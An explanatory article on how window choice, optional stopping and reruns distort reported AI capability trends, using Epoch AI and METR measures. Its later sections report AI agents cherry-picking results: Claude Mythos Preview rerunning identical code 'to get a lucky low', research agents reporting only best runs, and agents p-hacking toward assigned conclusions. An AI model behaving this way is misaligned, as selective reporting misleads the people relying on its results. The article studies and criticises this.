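# Selective time windows and optional stopping in reported AI capability and safety trends

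## What choices lie behind a reported AI trend?

A reported AI trend is a claim about how fast some measured property of AI systems changes over time. Companies, research groups and journalists often report that capabilities are improving faster than they used to, that progress has stalled, or that new models misbehave less often than old ones. Each claim rests on a short series of test results, usually one per model, in order of release. Someone chose which test to use, which models to count, where to start the series and when to stop measuring, and different choices can give a different trend. Statisticians know two forms of this problem well. One is choosing a time window because of how the data in it look. The other is optional stopping, which means looking at the results so far to decide whether to collect more data.

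In an invented example, a company releases one model each quarter for eight quarters and gives every model the same 200-question test.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 30 | 33 | 35 | 38 | 45 | 52 | 53 | 53 |

Analysts can draw different trends from the same eight scores, without any error in arithmetic, by starting or stopping the series at different points. A straight line through all eight rises by 3.8 percentage points a quarter, and no score lies more than four points from it, so progress looks steady. An analyst who writes just after F comes out finds that scores rose by 2.6 points a quarter from A to D and by 7 from D to F, and reports that progress has sped up by a factor of 2.7. Another analyst starts the series at F, finds a rise of half a point a quarter, and reports a stall.

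The factor of 2.7 is a slope ratio, which is the rate of rise after some date divided by the rate of rise before it.

Some of these ups and downs may be due to chance. A test with fixed questions and a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and each score comes from a snapshot, which is one version of a model or benchmark measured at one time. The 200 questions stand in for a much larger pool that the company might have used. A model able to answer half of that pool would typically score about 3.5 percentage points above or below 50% on 200 questions drawn at random. This chance variation is called sampling noise. More questions reduce it, but their difficulty matters too, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. Questions of similar difficulty separate models well within a narrow range of ability. Spreading the same number across many difficulties covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions,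 and so more noise, at each level.

With noise of 3.5 points, the evidence for an acceleration at D looks weak. If the true rate never changed, chance alone would produce a change of slope at least as large as the one at D, in either direction, about 19% of the time. That figure, 0.19, is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. Researchers in many fields accept a finding when its p-value falls below 0.05. An analyst who follows that rule and runs one test planned in advance will announce an effect 5% of the time when there is none. This false positive rate rises if the analyst tests again after every release. The evidence for the stall is no stronger. The scores of F, G and H are so noisy that the slope between them is uncertain by several points a quarter, so the steady rate of 3.8 could easily have continued.

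### The seven choices

Anyone who reports a trend makes at least seven choices, whether or not they notice making them.

- The measure. A different test may show a different pace, and so may the same test on a different scale.
- The models included. An analyst can keep every release, only the main ones, or only models that beat every earlier model, which makes a frontier series. In the invented data H merely ties with G, so a frontier series leaves it out.
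- The start date.
- The end date. Together with the start date it fixes the reporting window, the span between the first and last dates included in the trend.
- The breakpoint, the date at which the fitted trend may change slope. Moving it from D to C, one quarter earlier, cuts the slope ratio from 2.7 to 2.3.
- The number of test runs. Repeated runs average out some of the luck, provided the analyst fixed their number beforehand and did not simply stop at a good score.
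- The publication date. It determines which results could have been in the series at all. If the analyst who ended at F published after G and H came out, the omission needs a reason. If she published before, it needs none.

Whether to include a breakpoint at all is a substantive choice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a single break in its method for detecting accelerations and calls this a simplification, since a real acceleration might build up gradually.

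### How Epoch AI builds its capabilities index

The two most cited measures of AI capability both come out of a statistical model, and that model brings in choices of its own.

One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a single score for each AI model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. It exists because individual benchmarks wear out. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, so no single test can follow progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, met the difficulty with a version of item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The formula is

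expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope, which governs how sharply scores change with capability. (This slope belongs to one benchmark. It is not the slope of a trend over time.) When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI's description of the method gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. On WeirdML, a model with an ECI of 140 should therefore score 39%, and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. A ten-point rise in ECI should add 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so an analyst who tracked only one of these benchmarks would see very different progress depending on which one it was.

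A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The benchmarks can be placed on one scale because many models have been tested on several of them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks; the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scores alone cannot fix the scale. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to those two. A change in the rate at which ECI rises is meaningful, even though a single score such as 160 means nothing on its own.

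The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is fitted without release dates. Analysts add any trend line afterwards, when they choose which dates and models to include. Some choices are made earlier, because a model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to receive an ECI. A new model that nearly maxes out the older tests may therefore have to wait for results on harder ones. Epoch AI also warns that the scores of old models can shift as new data enter the joint fit, so two analysts who download the index on different days may work from slightly different histories. Another risk it notes is that developers may report only their flattering results, which it reduces by running tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

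More fundamentally, the index assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is false but assume it for simplicity. Their residuals show that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so the choice of benchmarks affects whose progress looks fast. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes its own version of the index, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and uses a different scale.

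### How METR measures time horizons

The other measure uses human working time instead of abstract points. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable human time, and METR relies on an expert's estimate for these. Each AI model then attempts every task several times (six in METR's current procedure), passing or failing each time.

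Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, turned these results into a single figure by fitting a curve for each model:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50%. So h is the time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that the model has an estimated 50% chance of solving. Here is the curve for an invented model with an h of two hours and a β of 1.

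| Human time for the task | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The horizon is the task length in the 50% column, which is two hours for this model. At 80% success, it would be 30 minutes. Neither figure measures how long a model can work alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length and always failed on another third.

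Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very uncertain. METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The error has grown as models approach the limit of the task suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of about 12 hours. The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR altered that model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better record on easy tasks made the curve steeper and moved the 50% point to shorter tasks.

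The trend is more robust than the individual points on it. A task that is unusually easy for its length raises every model's horizon, and an error shared by all the models has little effect on the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human task times in several ways and found that the doubling time, the period in which the horizon doubles, changed by no more than 10%. But the horizons themselves rose by 28–47% in the variation that accounted for failed human attempts.

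The reported growth rate also depends on which dates and tasks are included. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released from 2019 to 2025, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 each year. For 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 143 days, or nearly sixfold growth a year. On a different set of coding tasks, SWE-bench Verified, it was around 70 days, which would mean 37-fold growth a year if it lasted. They suspect that part of the gap comes from that benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code and may understate how long the easier tasks take an outsider.

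Whether progress is getting "faster" depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every seven months gains more hours with each doubling, but it is a straight line on the logarithmic scale that METR uses, where progress counts as faster only if the line bends upwards. Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on that scale are equally hard. They find that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A window covering the period when models crossed this easier range can therefore show rapid growth in the horizon without unusually rapid growth in ability.

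METR does not measure every model either. It skips some releases for lack of capacity and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR last added a point to the chart in May 2026, so a trend fitted to it today has an end date that the reader did not choose.

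### Sensitivity, selection and intent

One way to handle so many choices is to try many of them and publish all the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested 128 combinations of four measures, four rules for which models to include and eight curve shapes. Three of the measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration under every inclusion rule. The fourth, built from WeirdML, showed none, but it had only about a year of data from before the suspected change, too little to detect a break reliably. Someone who reported only one measure could therefore have found either strong evidence of acceleration or none, depending on the measure.

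Would that person have done anything wrong? Three separate matters are easy to confuse here, and the first is whether the result is sensitive to the window. Suppose a report shows only A to F from the invented series, under the heading "Progress has sped up". A reader with all eight scores can add G and H, keep the breakpoint at D, and find that the slope ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.5. This sensitivity is a good reason to trust the heading less.

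Calling a time window selective means claiming that the analyst chose it because of results she had already seen. The scores cannot show this. An analyst who published the week after F's release would print the same chart as one who already had results for G and H and left them out. To tell the two apart, a reader needs some record of what the analyst planned and what she knew at the time.

Selection can occur even when a researcher runs only one analysis, because she may have let the data determine which one, as Gelman and Loken (2013) describe in *The garden of forking paths*. Our analyst looks at her plot, sees a bend at D, and tests for a break there. If the bend had been at C, she would have tested for a break at C. The p-value of 0.19 does not account for this, so it makes the acceleration look less like chance than it should. The American Statistical Association has said that readers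 cannot properly interpret a p-value without knowing how many analyses the researchers ran and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, thinks readers must also know which analyses the researchers would have run if the data had been different.

Evidence of selection does not establish that the analyst intended to mislead, which depends on what she wanted readers to believe and whether she knew better. In *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), on the disputed work of the food researcher Brian Wansink, Gelman worries that when critics treat flawed analysis as misconduct, honest researchers face unfair accusations of cheating, and others conclude that their methods must be sound because they know they did not cheat.

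## Why does stopping at a favourable moment create false findings?

An analyst who tests at the 5% level after every batch of data, and stops at the first significant result, is more likely to get a false positive than one who runs a single planned test, because each extra test is another chance for one to occur. She also never collects the later data that might have overturned the finding.

Suppose a company's current model correctly answers 50% of a huge pool of questions, and a new version is exactly as good. An analyst gives the new version 100 questions and tests whether its score differs from 50%. If the p-value is below 0.05, she stops and announces a change. Otherwise she adds another 100 questions, tests all 200 together, and continues in the same way.

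If 1,000 analysts do this, each with different questions, about 50 will have a significant result after the first batch, as the 5% level implies, and stop. If all 1,000 had continued to 200 questions, about 50 would have had a significant result then too, but only about 17 would have had one both times, because half of the data would be new. The second look therefore adds about 33 false announcements to the original 50. This raises the false positive rate to 8.3%, although each test alone still has a 5% rate. About 33 of the 50 who stopped first would have lost their finding if they had collected one more batch.

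Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how much repeated testing raises the error rate and asked whether the increase is noticeable only after a very large number of tests. The upper row of this table gives their rates for normally distributed data added in equal batches. The lower row is for an analyst who discards the earlier batches and tests only the newest, so her error rate after k tests is 1 − 0.95^k.

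| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding each batch to the earlier data | 5% | 8% | 11% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| Starting afresh each time | 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% |

Five looks therefore nearly triple the error rate. The paper also covers outcomes with only two values, such as right and wrong answers, and the R-bloggers post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced nearly all of those rates to the first significant figure with 10,000 simulated series. An analyst can look ten times and keep the overall error rate at 5% if she plans the looks and requires a p-value below 1.07% at each, a threshold McPherson calculated in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

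With no limit on the number of looks, a false finding is certain. The new version's score settles towards 50% as the questions accumulate, but the difference needed for significance shrinks too, from about 10 percentage points at 100 questions to 1 point at 10,000 and 0.1 at a million. The test depends on the ratio of the observed difference to its typical chance error, and that ratio never settles. By 10,000 questions, the first 100 make up only 1% of the data, so the result is almost independent of the earlier one and has almost a fresh 5% chance of being a false positive. The same is true at a million questions and after every further hundredfold increase in data. Because each new chance needs so much more data, the overall false positive rate climbs slowly, reaching 53% after 1,000 looks.

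Early stopping also exaggerates real effects. If the new version were truly better by 2 points, an analyst who stopped at a significant improvement after 100 questions would report a gain of about 10 points.

### How small liberties add up

Few researchers vary only the amount of data. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated a researcher who takes several common liberties. They drew two groups of 20 observations from the same distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive, and repeated this 15,000 times for each scenario. They counted a run as a false positive if at least one of the permitted analyses gave a p-value below 0.05.

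| What the simulated researcher may do | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Take gender into account, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Both of the first two | 14.4% |
| All of the first three | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

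Each of these choices has a counterpart in AI testing. Someone with scores on two benchmarks can report only one, and someone who tried three prompts can leave one out.

In the simulations, the rate of false findings also depended on how much the data grew between the first look and the last. A researcher who started with 10 observations per group, and tested after each additional one up to 50, found a false effect 22% of the time. That is 41 looks, yet the rate is well below the 32% that Armitage and colleagues found for 50 looks, because the data grew only fivefold. Starting with 20 per group and testing after every 20 more gave 10.4%.

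To show how such liberties can produce a false finding with real people, Simmons and colleagues played songs to university students and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles had made them nearly a year and a half younger by birth date (p = 0.040). Every statement in their short report was true. It mentioned 20 students and an adjustment for their fathers' ages, but left out that 34 students had taken part, that some had heard a third song, and that the researchers had checked the results after every ten or so participants, with no planned end. Without the adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

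Simmons and colleagues cited an unpublished manuscript reporting a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data on the basis of interim results. The published version, *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012), gave a lower figure. Of roughly 2,000 psychologists, 56% said they had at some time checked for significance before deciding whether to collect more data, or 58% among those given an incentive to answer honestly. Between 16% and 23% admitted to stopping early because they had found the result they were looking for. These percentages count anyone who said they had ever done these things, so they don't show what share of published findings is affected.

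Companies face the same temptation when they run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,101 commercial tests whose owners could watch the significance level change daily. Many stopped their tests just as a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among the affected tests, stopping at that point raised the false share of announced effects from about a third to about 40%. The increase is modest because false effects were already common. Most of the tested changes did nothing, and 90% confidence is a lenient standard.

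### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians think a plan for stopping should not affect the conclusions drawn from the data. Suppose two analysts have the same 500 answers from the same model. One planned to collect 500 from the start, and the other checked after each hundred whether to stop. Judged by p-values, the second has weaker evidence, even though the data are the same. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, considered this unreasonable. They held that a researcher may collect data until she has made her point or runs out of time, money or patience, and does not need to correct for this afterwards.

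Their case rests on how Bayesian statistics treats evidence. An analyst begins with odds between two hypotheses, then multiplies them by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the Bayes factor for a true rate of 60% against a true rate of 50% is

(0.6^60 × 0.4^40) / 0.5^100 ≈ 7.5

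An analyst who began with even odds should now think 60% about 7.5 times as likely as 50%. To account for the stopping rule, we multiply the top and bottom of the Bayes factor by the probability that she stops, given the answers she has seen. That probability depends only on the answers, so it is the same under both hypotheses and cancels. The Bayes factor is therefore 7.5 with or without peeking.

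Rouder (2014), in *Optional Stopping: No Problem for Bayesians*, used simulation to test whether Bayesian odds stay accurate under optional stopping. He generated many experiments, some with a real effect and some with none, and let the simulated researcher stop when the evidence looked strong. He then grouped the experiments by their final odds. Among those that ended at ten to one in favour of an effect, about ten times as many had a real effect as had none, so the odds were still accurate.

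*Why Optional Stopping Can Be a Problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2021) replied that the guarantee depends on the prior, which states how plausible each possible size of effect is before the data come in. A Bayesian analysis needs a prior unless it compares two exact values, as in the example above. Rouder's simulation drew its real effects from the same prior that the analysis used. When de Heide and Grünwald repeated it with effects that did not follow the prior, the stated odds no longer matched the true proportions, and the mismatch depended on the stopping rule. In practice, most researchers use a default prior, chosen for convenience rather than belief. Some default priors change with the design of the study, including the planned amount of data, so the prior itself depends on the stopping rule. The guarantee does hold when the analyst really believes the prior, and for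 certain priors on quantities of secondary interest.

A common default shows what is at stake. If an analyst treats every possible difference between two models as equally plausible in advance, her 95% Bayesian interval is the same as the ordinary 95% confidence interval. By the argument about unlimited looks, she can always go on sampling until that interval excludes zero, even when the true difference is exactly zero. She can reply that her prior gave no weight to a difference of exactly zero, and by her own assumptions she has made no mistake. But someone who wants to know how often a company would announce an improvement that isn't there will not find this much comfort. That is a question about error rates, and in general the Bayesian calculation doesn't answer it. (Some Bayes factors do also limit the error rate however long the analyst goes on, and e-values build on this.)

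Simmons and colleagues raised the more practical objection that Bayesian methods would make p-hacking easier, because a researcher who can choose a prior, or choose between a Bayesian and a conventional test, has more analyses to try.

The Bayesian defence also applies only if the calculation includes all the data collected up to the stopping point. An analyst can stop whenever she likes, but the defence doesn't justify dropping runs that came out badly.

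### Rerunning a benchmark until the score pleases

Reruns of AI benchmarks often produce false findings this way. Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can score differently each time it is tested. Suppose a model averages 50% and its scores typically vary by 2 points from run to run. The best of five runs will average 52.3%, the best of ten 53.1% and the best of twenty 53.7%. If a company reruns the test until the model scores at least 52%, it has a 58% chance of succeeding within five runs and an 82% chance within ten. The model will then seem to lead an equally capable rival that was tested only once by two or three points.

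Keeping only the latest run produces more false positives than peeking at accumulating data. With ten looks at the 5% level, the false positive rate is 40% if each look uses only the latest run (lower row of the table above), and 19% if it pools all runs so far (upper row).

Changing the prompt between runs gives researchers another way to search for a favourable result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, used language models to measure two quantities with known values. The first was the share of peer reviews from 2020 written by AI, which should be zero because chatbots were not yet widely available. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which was half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for false effects of at least 3 percentage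 points. When a combination produced one, they tried it on the next model to be released, and the false effect disappeared in about 73% of cases on both questions. In a further check, planned publicly in advance, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the earlier model failed to produce one on the next. Most of these effects were therefore specific to a particular pairing of prompt and model. However, the 3-point threshold was low, since a conventional test on the 100 pairs of days they used would have required a shift of 9 points.

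Reruns and new prompts aren't wrong in themselves. Averaging several runs reduces noise, and a better prompt may reveal an ability that a poor one hid. Changing the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, can also make a large difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which models try to speed up a piece of code. It gives two best speedups for the older Claude Opus 4.6, 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Mythos Preview reached 399 times, so it is either far ahead of Opus 4.6 or slightly behind it, depending on which scaffold the older model gets. Because these are best results, a fair comparison also requires the same number of attempts for each model.

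Automated research systems can make such selections without a human choosing a run. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues examined two of them, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, which run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. According to a news report reposted by Library Learning Space, both systems sometimes ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) lists this after-the-fact selection among four faults found in the same two systems, along with a preference for easier benchmarks.

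### How Claude Mythos Preview recorded a lucky measurement

The same system card describes an unusually clear case, in a section on how Mythos Preview falls short of Anthropic's own researchers. A user had asked the model to make some code run faster, and the model finished by running about 160 more experiments. It named most of them "grind", "grind2" or "finalgrind", and in these it timed identical code repeatedly. In its notes, it gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but also recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST".

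Anthropic describes that time as an outlier of about two standard deviations, which would make the typical variation between timings about 0.05 microseconds. If the timings follow a bell curve, a single run has about a 2% chance of being that fast. In 160 runs we should expect three or four such times, and the chance of at least one is about 97%. Even if only half of the experiments were pure reruns, that chance would be 84%. These figures are rough because timing errors tend to be lopsided, with more slow outliers than fast ones. The new best was 1.4% faster than the median, but that is no evidence that the code had improved.

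A finished chart can't show whether someone selected a result, but here the working notes do. One note reads "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". In its reasoning, the model dismissed a time of 7.656 as within noise, then proposed another run "to try for a new record". Elsewhere it planned eight more runs "to get a lucky low". The notes also include the median, so they would not mislead someone who read all of them, but someone who received only the best time would be misled.

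Anthropic found the case by searching internal reports of problems with Claude. It considers the examples it chose representative of broader issues, but they can't be used to estimate how often the model behaves this way. The timings in this case came from ordinary work, not from an evaluation of Mythos Preview, so they don't show that the model's published scores are maxima reached by luck.

### Do AI agents p-hack when they analyse data?

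AI agents now do much of the analysis people used to do, and this year several groups tested whether they p-hack. In the simplest failure, the agent is under no pressure to find a significant result. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, real behavioural data on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. Claude Code compared every pair of variables and picked out the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019), which it described as a clear gradient. Ten variables make 45 pairs, so we should expect two or three significant results by chance even if none of the variables were related.

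Other experiments gave agents a reason to prefer one answer. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and told another to find no link in the same health survey. Both had to make defensible choices. The first found a link with a p-value of 0.0006, and the second found none, with a p-value of 0.855. The two estimates are compatible. The first agent found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for each 10 units of vitamin D, which is within the second agent's 95% interval of −0.05 to +0.06 in the same units. The second agent's analysis was much less precise, which made it easier to find no link.

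In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a short statement of belief, such as one for or against immigration, and told it to use its best statistical judgment. They did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view, and then chose one of the 100 to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the results reported by agents with opposing assigned beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data.

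In the complete logs, agents with opposite beliefs got almost identical results in the first round. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, as each agent responded to unwelcome results by trying another model, and their final choices widened the gap further. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes, a gap remained, but it was less than half as large. Choices of analysis were therefore enough to produce disagreement, but the real data allowed more of it.

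Some evidence points the other way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents carried out machine-learning research and wrote it up. Seven of 11 people asked expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick. A review of the agents' code and raw output found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results, and they had dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative ones, though two projects are a small sample. Miao and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which ordinary prompts, even ones that hinted at a preferred result, shifted agents' estimates only modestly, and only explicit prompting produced substantial p-hacking. How much an agent p-hacks seems to depend heavily on what the user asks for and how many analyses the agent can try.

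*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret A/B tests. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, for example by removing days with unfavourable results. Some users asked it whether their change had a significant effect in any seven-day period. Others named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked for valid reasons to remove it, and such requests occasionally worked. The paper gives no rate, so these cases show only that the problem occurs in practice. Daley and colleagues point out that analysts' limited time used to restrict this kind of search, but an agent can check another time window in seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across time windows, exclusions made after the fact, and tests extended once someone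 has seen the results.

Checking the finished analysis is a weak safeguard. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, each agent searched 100 models in about 15 minutes, at a cost of about $1.68. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reported analyses. Panels of three human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority of the panel passed 78% of them. The reviewers saw the method behind the one reported result but had no record of the other 99 models.

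## How do start and end dates create a trend?

Start and end dates matter most in short windows, because chance affects a trend line through three or four scores far more than one through twelve.

### Why short windows are so noisy

Suppose n models come out at equal intervals of length d, and each score misses the true trend by a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, the slope of the best-fitting line has a typical chance error, or standard error, of

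standard error = (σ / d) × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

In the invented series of eight quarterly models, σ was about 3.5 percentage points and d was one quarter. The formula gives these errors for windows of different lengths.

| Number of models | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error (points a quarter) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Halving the number of models multiplies the standard error of the slope by about 2.8, or slightly more when the series is very short. A factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2) comes from having half as many scores to average out the noise. The other factor of 2 comes from the shorter time span, because the same error in a score tilts a line twice as much when the line is half as long. Offsetting this by reducing the noise in each score would take about eight times as many questions per model.

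For the invented stall from F to H, the standard error is 2.5, so the steady rate of 3.8 is only 1.3 standard errors above the observed slope.

Real series are often noisier than the formula implies, because neighbouring errors tend to go in the same direction. A hot year often follows another hot year, and consecutive models from one developer may share a strength on the same benchmarks. Such points carry less information than the same number of independent points would.

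### Why the ends pull hardest

The slope of a fitted line is a weighted sum of the scores, and each score's weight is proportional to its distance from the middle date. If H, the last of the eight models, had scored 10 points higher, the slope would have been 0.83 points a quarter steeper. Adding 10 points to E, near the middle, would have made it only 0.12 steeper, and adding 10 points to A, the first model, would have made it 0.83 shallower. In a window of three evenly spaced models, the middle score has no effect on the slope.

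An isolated point at one end has even more influence. Epoch AI fits a line to the ten models that led its index among those without a reasoning feature, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The line rises by about 6 points a year. The next model after GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, came out almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points higher. Without GPT-4, the line starts at Claude 3 Opus and rises by 10.8 points a year, about two thirds faster.

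Both figures are accurate for their windows. Epoch AI starts at GPT-4 because it considers it the first model in its standard data that was truly at the frontier, and starting in 2024 would leave out a year in which the record barely rose. But the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130, so the slower rate depends heavily on one of the least certain scores in the series. Any claim that progress sped up in 2024 is also uncertain, because it depends on the rate before 2024.

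### What a search over windows turns up

The eight invented models form six windows of three consecutive models. If the true rate were a steady 3.8 points a quarter, the fastest of the six windows would on average show a rise of about 7 points a quarter, and the slowest about half a point. These rates match those in the two invented headlines, the acceleration from D to F and the stall from F to H. An analyst could typically find both an acceleration and a stall in a company's results even if its models improved at a constant rate.

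Longer series contain more windows to search. A series of eight models has 21 windows of three or more consecutive models, and a series of 13 has 66. Most of these windows overlap, so they are not 66 separate chances of a false finding, and a fair test has to account for both the overlap and the number of windows searched. Short windows produce most of the false findings because they are the most numerous and the most variable.

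Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, drawn from data it accessed on 1 September 2026, shows how much the choice of start and end dates can matter with real scores. It lists 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI describes the whole series as a straight line that rises by 14 points a year. The rates below use only the first and last score in each window.

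| Window | Dates | ECI at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | September 2024 to June 2026 | 136.64 to 162.48 | 14.9 |
| o3 to GPT-5 Pro | April to October 2025 | 147.06 to 150.29 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | October 2025 to April 2026 | 150.29 to 161.71 | 21.1 |

Over the whole year from o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the rate was 14.4 points a year, almost exactly the long-run figure, but an analyst who compared the two half-year windows could report that progress tripled in speed in October 2025. The contrast remains when every score is used, as lines fitted to all the models in the two windows rise by 7.7 and 19.8 points a year.

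Much of the contrast comes from GPT-5 Pro, which ends one window and starts the other. It scored 2.2 points below Epoch AI's line, while o3 scored 1.4 points above it and GPT-5.5 Pro 1.6 above. A low score at this shared endpoint makes the earlier rate look slower and the later rate faster. The upper end of GPT-5 Pro's 90% interval is 152.47. With that score, the two rates would be 11.4 and 17.0, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3.1. Anyone who announced a slowdown in October 2025 should have expected fast growth over the next few months even if the underlying trend had not changed, because later models would probably score closer to the line.

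The 13 scores are typically about 1.2 points from the line. A rate calculated from two models half a year apart therefore has a standard error of about 3.3 points a year, so each of the short-window rates is a little over two standard errors from 14 points a year. That would be borderline evidence of a real change if the analyst had fixed the window in advance. But 13 models make 78 possible pairs of endpoints, and an analyst who picks these pairs for their contrast has in effect searched the others too.

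Longer windows give much more consistent rates. If the window ends at Claude Fable 5, starting at any of the first six models in the table makes it at least ten months long and gives a rate between 13.4 and 15.0 points a year. Starting at a later model gives a rate between 6.0 and 18.4.

### A summer without a record

Epoch AI's full list includes 20 models released between 12 June and 13 August 2026, and none beat the record of 162.48 that Claude Fable 5 had set on 9 June. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.59 in July. An analyst writing in mid-August could have cited these 20 releases as evidence of a plateau.

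The evidence for a slowdown was weak even then. The record had stood for 65 days, and earlier records in the series had lasted 96 and 104 days. Claude Opus 5 scored about 2 points below the trend line, but well within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model, which was roughly 160 to 169. Opus 5 was also only 0.9 points below the record, much less than the uncertainty in the two scores, so it might have been the more capable model.

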